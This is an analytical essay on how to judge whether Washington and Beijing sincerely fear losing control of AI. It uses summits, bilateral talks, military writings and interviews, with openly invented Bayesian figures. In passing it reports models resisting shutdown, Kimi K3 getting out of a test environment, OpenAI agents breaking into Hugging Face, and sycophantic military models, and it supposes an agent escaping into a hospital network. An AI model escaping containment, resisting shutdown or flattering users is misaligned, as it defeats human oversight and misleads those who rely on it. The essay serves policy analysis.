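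The Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Beijing thus cited American fears to support global governance while one of its newspapers rejected an American company's proposal to slow down. This would be convenient for a government that feigned concern, but also for one that was worried about AI and suspected that the pause was a trick to keep China behind.

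### Reading Washington the same way

An analyst in Beijing can apply the same tests to American texts. In September 2026 President Trump rejected guardrails on AI, and a Straits Times headline describes him as brushing off "AI doomsaying" to protect the American lead over China. Taken literally, the remarks suggest that he doesn't believe AI could escape human control, or doesn't think it would matter much.

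But a worried president who wanted to stay ahead would also have reason to sound confident. Suppose half of all sincere leading powers would publicly dismiss the danger, and 80 per cent of insincere ones would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, so a dismissal lowers the probability of sincerity from 40 per cent to about 29 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the remarks should count against American concern without ruling it out.

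Trump sounded less absolute in Shenzhen in November, because objecting to global rules leaves room for American ones. But a president visiting China has reasons to be agreeable, so his softer tone is weak evidence that he had become more worried. The same words would be stronger evidence if he had said them to an American audience that wanted no rules at all.

The main American policy document is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its instructions and recommendations are addressed mainly to federal agencies, so its domestic audience is clearer than that of TC260's framework. CAICT summarised it as more than 90 recommendations for accelerating innovation, which fairly describes the plan's main purpose but leaves out a section on research into making AI systems interpretable, controllable and robust. A Chinese official who relied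 on this summary would make the same mistake as an American who read only the words "first priority" in TC260's framework.

### Repetition, detail and domestic readers

Repetition is the weakest evidence of sincerity, since officials repeat their leader's phrases whatever they believe. Repetition over several years is slightly stronger evidence, because a government's reasons for feigning concern change over that time. Beijing kept the warning in its framework after Washington had begun to sell it some AI chips, which weakened one possible reason for feigning concern but did not remove it, since Beijing still wanted better chips.

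Detail is more useful when it changes what a government is claiming. Between 2024 and 2026, TC260 went from saying that AI might one day seek power to saying that some models already resist shutdown. That moves its stated position from "loss of control could happen" towards "it could happen soon". But TC260 took its examples from published industry reports, which any government could copy. It also avoided the most awkward example, Kimi K3. That model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. Naming it would have embarrassed a Chinese company and shown that Beijing thought Chinese systems could cause a loss of control.

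A domestic audience probably adds most to a document's value as evidence, since a government harms itself by misleading its own regulators. Suppose that 60 per cent of sincere governments would put a detailed warning about loss of control into guidance for their own officials, and 30 per cent of insincere ones would. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises the probability of sincerity from 40 to 57 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the speech in the earlier example. A new version of the framework doesn't justify doubling the odds again, because TC260 was likely to keep the passage once it was there, and only additions count as new evidence.

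Even 57 per cent would apply only to the belief that AI could escape human control. It would be little guide to whether Beijing would make sacrifices to prevent an escape, because the framework is not binding and no Chinese company has to delay a model to comply with it.

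## Summit declarations and talks between governments

A government can word its own framework as it likes, but when it negotiates a joint declaration, diplomats remove or blur whatever any party can't accept. Signing a declaration on AI safety makes a government look responsible and gets it a place among the countries discussing the rules, and the text rarely obliges it to do anything. Most governments would sign whether or not they feared runaway AI, so a signature is very weak evidence of belief.

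The negotiations over a declaration can be more informative than its text. An analyst can look at which governments refuse to sign and why, which words each government disputes, whom it sends, and what it asks for in return.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England. Alongside misuse, the declaration mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is fairly close to loss of control. But a Chinese government with no fear of AI would still have signed. The signatories promised little more than to study the risks together and keep meeting, and the invitation itself was valuable to Beijing because some British politicians had wanted to exclude China.

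In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed a more specific statement in Seoul. Its list of severe risks included AI systems that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves. China attended but did not sign. This is weak evidence that Beijing did not fear such systems at the time. A government that feared them would have welcomed that passage, but Beijing may have objected to other parts of the text or to a process led by American allies.

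The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, shows that a refusal to sign can be misleading. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, while the British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address national security. Someone who only counted signatures would have concluded that China was more worried about AI than Britain, which was already funding a large institute to test frontier models.

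In February 2026 the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration from India's summit in New Delhi. The declaration was voluntary and dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI, so the United States had apparently been able to accept the text without changing its position.

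### Geneva, May 2024

A government has more trouble hiding its views in talks with one other government than at a summit of dozens, because each side has to respond to what the other says. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and the foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency channel.

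The two governments held the talks in Geneva the following May, and a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The foreign ministry official in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese team, which suggests Beijing saw the meeting more as part of its relationship with Washington than as a technical discussion.

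A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would probably have asked what American laboratories had seen in their tests, and its delegation could still have complained about chips afterwards. A government feigning fear to get chips would have sounded alarmed and offered safety measures in exchange. The delegation instead asked for relief from the controls without pretending to share the fear. If the four accounts are accurate, the Geneva talks are evidence that Chinese officials were neither very worried in 2024 nor pretending to be.

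Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for Chinese officials' dismissal of the risk that AI could escape human control. One is that they naturally suspect a trap whenever Washington proposes to limit a technology, in which case they might have been hiding some real concern. The other is that they were "not as AGI-pilled as the United States", meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. In that case their dismissal was sincere.

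Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was ignorant of the risks or uninterested in such systems. His evidence is that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and complain about their own lack of computing power. But the people in Geneva were mostly diplomats. All these recollections are about two years old, and the officials the newspaper names are American.

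### The nuclear agreement

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Under that wording, AI could still sort radar signals or recommend targets, so the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement too broadly as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article in the AI Safety in China newsletter.

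Biden and Xi gave up little by agreeing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even a president who had never heard of runaway AI would want to make that decision personally. The agreement also included no inspections, so neither side could tell whether the other was keeping it. The timing is the best reason to treat the agreement as evidence of sincere concern. Biden had about two months left in office and could offer Beijing little in return, so Xi probably wasn't trading the promise for a concession.

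A more worried government could have gone further. Sun has suggested bringing in Britain, France and Russia and adding detailed procedures for assessing risks, but neither government had taken either step before the talks lapsed.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with Beijing, but found the team uninterested. This is stronger evidence of a lack of American concern in 2025 than the refusal to sign the Paris statement. The United States could have objected to many parts of that statement, while the dialogue committed it only to further meetings. A president who feared that a Chinese laboratory might lose control of AI would have had good reason to continue the talks, even if the first meeting had gone badly.

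### Beijing, May 2026

Mythos, an Anthropic model, revived the talks. It could break into computer systems so effectively that the company withheld it from public release. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had quietly discussed an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing initially treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It later began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms and infrastructure remained exposed.

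Lee's account makes the Chinese concern believable, because any government would dislike being hacked. But like Chen Yixin's article, it mainly shows fear of misuse by Americans, which would be enough reason for Beijing to want crisis talks.

The summit took place on 13–15 May, and the two governments described its results very differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Although the document is about benefits for workers and farmers, it also covers nuclear weapons in Iran and North Korea, so AI was evidently not among the security issues that the White House most wanted to publicise.

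Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the aim was to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", which is also a concern about misuse. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to the headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

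Bessent had said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but in late September the two leaders were still announcing that they would set up the dialogue. Governments that expected to lose control of AI soon would presumably have moved faster, though trade negotiations over the summer could have delayed even governments that sincerely feared this.

### Washington, September 2026

Before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his new name for AI, "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also". According to The Tribune's *Super Intelligence will be a big topic*, the two sides had not agreed on more ambitious ideas, such as showing each other new models in advance or extending oversight to Chinese open-source systems. The second idea is a good test of whether Beijing fears losing control of AI, because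 nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. But Beijing might refuse American oversight of these models even if it were worried, because Chinese companies compete abroad by giving them away.

Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. He also said they should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. In Chinese diplomacy, "guarding against each other" is probably a mild complaint about export controls. That complaint is a much smaller part of the message than it was in Geneva.

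The leaders agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), matches the American one on both points. Neither list mentions loss of control in describing them. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

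The two governments publicly differed over what to call the technology. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), both countries agreed to call it super intelligence. Beijing kept writing "AI" and replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. An analyst shouldn't infer anything from this about whether either government fears the technology. A dispute over whether an "incident" includes a laboratory's own system escaping would have been much more revealing, but if there was one, it took place in private.

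The one change on the American side was that Bessent now suggested the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In May he had said the aim was to keep models away from non-state actors. OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face, which is a plausible reason for a sincere official to add uncontrollable agents. But leaving them out after the break-in would have been odd, so the addition shows only that Bessent had noticed the danger.

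Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Beijing gains from the dialogue whatever it believes about AI, because regular talks between what Bessent called the "two AI superpowers" give China equal status.

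### Shenzhen, November 2026

In the 10 November speech in which he promised an exchange of testing methods, Bessent also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Two governments would have this reason to talk even if they trusted their own AI completely. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other planned talks would concern misuse.

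On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If Beijing had professed concern only to get chips, this would have been an obvious moment to threaten to withdraw from the dialogue. Xi instead told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is modest evidence that Beijing has other reasons for professing concern. Bessent also complained of "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip Washington lets China buy, so Beijing may want American chips less than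 it would if it were feigning concern to get them.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reported that neither side put this in a written statement. The Chinese account of the meeting has nothing about military decisions.

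Even if Bessent reported the conversation accurately, the promise is looser than the nuclear one. A person can be "involved" in a decision by approving a machine's recommendation in two seconds, and the word "major" excludes smaller operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

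Bessent may have presented a general exchange of views as an achievement, since he listed it among the main results of the trip. Or Xi may have agreed but preferred not to commit the armed forces in public. A government that really feared autonomous weapons would want the rule in writing so that it could instruct its own officers and hold its rival to the same words. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons at least appeared in the White House's written account.

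Bessent's claim will deserve more weight if the rule about military decisions appears in the planned memorandum on crisis communication or in any statement from the next Trump-Xi meeting, and Beijing publishes it in Chinese. The two militaries agreed in September to sign the memorandum as soon as possible, and Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What use of the incident channel would show

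The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November. Reuters' sources said that communication relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. The delay is weak evidence about sincerity, because the channel requires substantial preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Making these preparations would be better evidence of sincerity than the September announcement, because a government that wanted only the prestige of a hotline could skip them.

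Triolo expects one trigger would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. Suppose a Veranian company's agent escapes from a test and enters a hospital network in a rival country. If Verania calls before the rival has noticed, it makes a risky private admission that an insincere government would usually avoid.

A call after the rival has discovered the intrusion is much less informative. By then Verania needs an excuse, and "our agent escaped" is a good one even if Veranian spies sent the agent. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

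Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability that a rival government is sincere is 40 per cent. If 50 per cent of sincere governments and 10 per cent of insincere ones would report an escape before the victim noticed it, the likelihood ratio is 5, and an early report raises the probability of sincerity to 77 per cent. If 80 per cent of sincere governments and 70 per cent of insincere ones would report it after the victim noticed, the ratio is about 1.14, and a late report raises the probability only to 43 per cent.

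What Verania shares on the call is also evidence of its sincerity. It could hand over the agent's logs, the addresses the agent was using and a way to shut it down. This information would help the rival stop the agent and check whether a person had been directing it. It would also expose how the Veranian company builds its systems, and an insincere government would have less reason to accept that exposure. Calls that only accuse the rival's companies would not be evidence of whether Verania fears its own.

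A long silence would be hard to interpret, because there might have been no serious incidents or companies might have hidden them from their own governments. The other government could judge best after an incident became public, when it could check whether it had received a warning. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information, so outside analysts might never learn of an early, honest call that could be excellent evidence for the government that received it.

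## Military writings on whether AI can be controlled

An officer who misinforms colleagues about a weapon may get them killed, so there is more reason to be candid in military writing than in speeches to foreigners. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study of Chinese journal articles, argues that their authors write mainly for other Chinese defence experts and are unlikely to mislead them on purpose. Criticising the PLA in print can also harm a writer's career, which makes admissions of weakness more believable.

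But journal articles are contributions to a debate. They show what their authors were willing to say and what editors allowed, which may be far from what the armed forces have decided. Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence the PLA. Many work outside it and probably know little about secret programmes, while those who know more are unlikely to publish it. Authors also have their own interests. For example, a laboratory that wants money for testing has a reason to emphasise how unreliable AI weapons are.

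### Three meanings of control

Suppose Verania sends an AI-guided drone to patrol its coast. If the drone sinks a ferry after mistaking it for a warship, the problem is reliability. If a captain lets the drone fire without the admiral's permission, the problem is command authority, meaning who decides when to use force. If the drone ignores an order to stop and prevents its operators from disconnecting it, the problem is loss of control.

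In China, command authority includes the Communist Party's authority over the army. A party leader who worried only about disloyal generals would still want weapons under the control of humans he had chosen.

Most military texts about controlling AI concern reliability or command authority, and every armed force wants both. Suppose that 98 per cent of armed forces that fear runaway AI would publicly demand human control of weapons, as would 95 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, so such a demand would raise the probability that an armed force fears runaway AI from 40 per cent to only about 41 per cent.

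### What Chinese defence experts doubted

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. The writers generally hoped that AI would help China catch up with the American military or overtake it, but many didn't trust existing systems. Some pointed out that China had not fought a war for over four decades and so had little combat data for training AI. Others wrote that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, or that a system whose reasoning nobody could explain might help start a war.

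Nearly all of these doubts are about reliability. Bresnick's table of concerns about trust has eight entries under "explainability" and only two under "controllability". One of those two is close to a concern about loss of control, namely that humans may not be able to control AI systems totally and that this could endanger society. But only two papers support the controllability entries, and their titles concern the laws of war and crimes involving AI weapons.

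The small number doesn't show that Chinese experts were unworried. Bresnick searched for articles that paired AI with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and did not search for *shikong* or any other term for losing control. The sample also ends in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of the doubts may be second-hand, because several entries in the table cite a Chinese article about the US Army's difficulties with AI. That article is weaker evidence of what the PLA thinks about its own systems.

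CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* quotes Bresnick as saying that many Chinese experts fear "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation. This summary of the research is accurate, but it is easy to misread as a fear of losing control of the AI itself. "Uncontrollable" describes the escalation, which could happen even if both armies' machines obeyed orders perfectly, because they could react to each other faster than their leaders could talk.

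### The army's newspaper

The PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so its articles are closer to an approved position than journal articles are. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles. They predicted large advantages from AI but also acknowledged malfunctions, biased data, ethical dilemmas and manipulation by an enemy. A military could worry about all of these without believing that an AI system might resist its operators.

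For the 2026 War on the Rocks essay *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, the political scientist Jaehwan Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and searched them for phrases such as "the commander decides". The number of articles that gave a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, which accounts for most of this apparent growth in anxiety. Lim treats the repetition as evidence of "institutional commitment" rather than sincerity, because nothing appears in the newspaper without authorisation. The commitment is to command authority, and the usual justification is that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war, which would apply even if the machine never disobeyed.

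Xi may have another reason to care about command authority. By January 2026, five of the six people he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. Lim thinks that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes AI will compensate for them. According to a summary by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, Lim also found that the military press often discusses falsified data but rarely connects it with the purges, which give officers a reason to hide bad news. This gap in coverage shows that the PLA's published list of worries about AI is incomplete.

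Some articles present command authority as the remedy for unreliable AI. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes a PLA Daily article that favoured a division of labour in which humans plan and AI executes. According to DT Next's account, the article held that commanders should make the final decision, to guard against errors from AI's "black-box nature". South China Morning Post's *China's military warned against dangers of AI sycophancy on battlefield* reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily warned about models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such models could reinforce commanders' prejudices and ignore alternatives, according to the newspaper. The danger here is that the model is too agreeable, which is almost the opposite of resisting human direction.

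### A passage that does mean loss of control

On 21 January 2025 the PLA Daily published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an unusual article by two scholars at China's National Defense University, the PLA's highest academic institution. Rong and Hu use the English abbreviation "AGI", so they clearly mean artificial general intelligence and not just general-purpose software. Hu Xiaofeng held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

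In one passage, Rong and Hu ask whether people could still supervise and control AGI if it surpassed them: "Facing powerful AGI in the future, can we truly control it?" They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent, and say some researchers think humans may be unable to supervise a superintelligent system.

This passage concerns loss of control rather than reliability or command authority. Rong and Hu worry elsewhere about countries deploying immature AGI weapons, which is a reliability problem, but here the danger comes from a system that is too capable. Command authority is a more plausible reading, because the previous paragraph asks whether commanders should give AGI the authority to fire. But commanders can choose whether to delegate that authority, whereas this passage asks whether people would be able to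 control AGI at all.

The passage shows that two scholars who help to educate China's senior officers knew the argument, and that the army's newspaper was willing to publish it. They had little obvious reason to feign concern, since they were addressing Chinese soldiers and asked nothing of foreigners. But they pose the question without answering it, and give no date. They don't suggest that a Chinese system might escape, or that China should give up any capability in order to prevent an escape. The passage is modest evidence that some people in the PLA think loss of control could happen, and almost no evidence about the other three claims that make up a sincere belief.

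Rong and Hu also put other priorities first in the rest of the article, concluding that the first tasks are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. They say that AI must remain under human control, but their stated reason is that people might misuse it "in moments of passion or impulse". An analyst who quoted only the demand for control would mistake a warning about misuse for one about AI escaping control.

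The article's translator, who worked with AI assistance, found no public follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek's models. If the question of whether AI can be controlled had alarmed the leadership, more articles would probably have followed, unless the discussion became secret.

### The arms control white paper

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 is closer to diplomacy than to military debate. In the text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government says that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". "Unauthorized" best fits a concern about command authority, though it could also cover a malfunction, a hacked weapon or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. The government also calls for a quality control system and a way of responding to risks,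 but specifies neither.

The white paper also says, in a single sentence, that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and that it is advancing its military AI. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, interprets the paper as a sign that Beijing intends to shape new security norms. A government with that aim would include a passage on human control whether or not it feared losing control.

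In March 2026 Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that weapons must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway". But Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about the Pentagon's reported demand that American companies allow unrestricted use of their AI. The question gave him an easy opportunity to criticise Washington, so the phrase is weak evidence that the Chinese government fears losing control of AI.

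### American directives and doctrine

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original directive's list of possible causes of failure, which includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. These are all reliability problems except for cyberattacks, in which an enemy directs the harm.

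The 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. These would help against some runaway systems, but not against one that could prevent its own deactivation.

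On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum's aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

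The Pentagon's doctrine for choosing targets, which it revised in April 2026 but did not release, gives a better idea of what American officers expect than more public documents do. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine envisages systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring" and that it says future wars may require completely autonomous ones. The doctrine also says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

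The two statements can both be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. But the doctrine is better evidence of what the Pentagon would accept, since it was written for American forces and not for the public. It suggests that the Pentagon would give up some command authority for speed. Officers who feared runaway AI would have more reason to hesitate, although they might accept the danger if they expected China to automate first.

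A Chinese journal article is a poor comparison for any of these texts. Unlike the directive, which American officials must follow, the article has no binding force. When Bresnick wrote in 2024, the PLA had not released official guidance on how it would use AI in war, so foreigners may be comparing American rules with Chinese opinions.

### Whether the doubts slow anything down

If either force took its published doubts seriously enough to make sacrifices for them, it might slow the adoption of AI, insist on human approval or spend more on testing. There is little sign that China is slowing adoption. Liu (2026) reported that the PLA Daily urged the armed forces in April 2026 to integrate AI faster, and in July Xi called for more military use of AI and autonomous technology. In August InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported on an article in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal,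 in which the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University said he wanted AI to automate decisions in real time. His position is in some tension with the PLA Daily's insistence that commanders decide.

Chinese soldiers may be more cautious than their superiors want. Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*, a Vietnamese report on a May 2026 PLA Daily article, says that some units distrusted their new equipment, including intelligent and unmanned systems, and stored it away like treasure. This is revealed concern, because the soldiers acted on their doubts. But PLA Daily blamed poor training and told commanders to use the equipment boldly, treating the distrust as a fault to correct.

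Procurement notices are a better test than articles, because the PLA writes them to obtain equipment. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of published requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to identify the PLA's priorities in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. These requests show what the PLA wanted, which may differ from what it received. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* warns that outsiders can't reliably measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

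Washington is also speeding up its work on military AI. In a memo reported on 2 December 2026, Pentagon officials set near-term deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Both governments still endorse human control, as they did in their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but neither appears to be delaying military AI because it might escape.

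Spending on testing would be easier to misinterpret. Some of the experts Bresnick studied wanted standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles and special facilities for testing unmanned equipment. If the PLA paid for these, it would mainly be acting on its experts' doubts about reliability. An order for equipment to isolate an AI agent that was resisting shutdown would be much better evidence that the PLA feared loss of control, as would an exercise in which officers had to regain control of their own system while it tried to stop them.

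The revised Directive 3000.09 may provide a similar test of the Pentagon's beliefs. Shorter testing could simply mean that officials fear falling behind China more than they fear accidents. Weakening the requirement that operators be able to deactivate a system would be harder to reconcile with a fear of runaway AI, because keeping that requirement would barely delay deployment.

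## Interviews and surveys of officials and experts

Interviews and surveys can reveal opinions that never appear in official documents, which contain only what an institution was willing to publish. But the few officials who could stop a dangerous AI project rarely answer researchers' questions, so researchers ask people at some distance from them, such as former negotiators, academic advisers, laboratory staff and students. Their answers show less about what the government believes than the officials' answers would.

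### Former negotiators

Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Joe Biden's National Security Council, said in a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, that Beijing gave Biden's team the "cold shoulder" when the team first proposed discussing AI safety. He said this was partly because Beijing was unhappy about export controls. According to Gewirtz, Chinese officials came round after realising that other countries expected China and the United States to lead and that the subject had little downside for Beijing.

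If Gewirtz is right, Beijing's agreement to discuss AI safety is weak evidence that it feared AI. But negotiators have to guess why the other side acts as it does, as the Americans did in the Geneva talks with Chinese officials. Gewirtz doesn't claim to know whether Biden's team "wore them down or won them over".

Gewirtz also said that the Trump administration at first mocked AI safety and took it more seriously only after Anthropic started briefing people on Mythos. A Chinese analyst could conclude that American concern is recent, while keeping in mind that Gewirtz worked for Trump's predecessor.

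### Talks between non-officials

In Track 2 dialogues, scholars and retired officials can speak more freely than diplomats because they don't commit their governments to anything. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's CISS have held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In a July transcript from Brookings (2026), an American participant said that "mutual anxiety" about AI and national security seemed to unite the two countries. The worry described there was an unintended war, not AI escaping human control.

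The dialogue's fourteen rounds give each side time to ask follow-up questions and to notice when an answer changes. Brookings credits the dialogue with exploring new issues before the governments had fully developed their positions. The participants published a shared glossary in August 2024, and China Daily quotes Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, as saying that work on definitions helped to show "where our risk perceptions actually diverge". Definitions matter particularly for loss of control, which Chinese writers generally treat as the opposite of control, according to Tsinghua CISS. People who disagree about what control requires will therefore also disagree about when it has been lost. Such disagreements are easier to detect by asking in person than with a questionnaire.

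A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has produced much stronger language. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a 2024 statement from the series that warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" from misuse and loss of control. Andrew Yao and two other prominent Chinese figures signed it alongside Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio. The signatures are good evidence of what those three people think, but not of how many Chinese scientists agree, because people who don't take the danger seriously have little reason to attend the dialogues.

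### Two readings of Beijing in 2026

Matt Sheehan, interviewed by ChinaTalk alongside Gewirtz, had asked people involved in TC260's second framework what its new passages on AI safety meant. They told him in September 2025 that the subject was on the agenda but that "we don't know what we think about it". Sheehan concluded that before Mythos the issue had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials had not made up their minds about it. When Mythos appeared, some of his contacts described officials who saw an ordinary cybersecurity problem, while others described officials who seemed shaken.

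After returning from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that contacts close to the regulators defined "safety" in practice as security and control of information. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. Graylin judged that proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction" and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists had better prospects.

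A common objection to interviews, that people tell a foreign visitor what the visitor wants to hear, doesn't undermine either account. An official trying to please Sheehan would have professed concern instead of admitting to having no view, and Graylin's contacts did not flatter their own system. Other remarks Graylin heard are easier to discount. Several people argued that American chip restrictions made Chinese models less safe by leaving less computing power for tests, and the most common request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists.

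Paul Triolo attended the same conference as Graylin and, in the same publication, described a "major evolution in thinking" about AI safety. Triolo wrote mainly about evaluation laboratories and governance institutes, while Graylin relied on developers and people close to the regulators, so much of their disagreement probably comes from whom each met. The two readings are also compatible, since a government can debate a new danger while its regulators work mostly on censorship.

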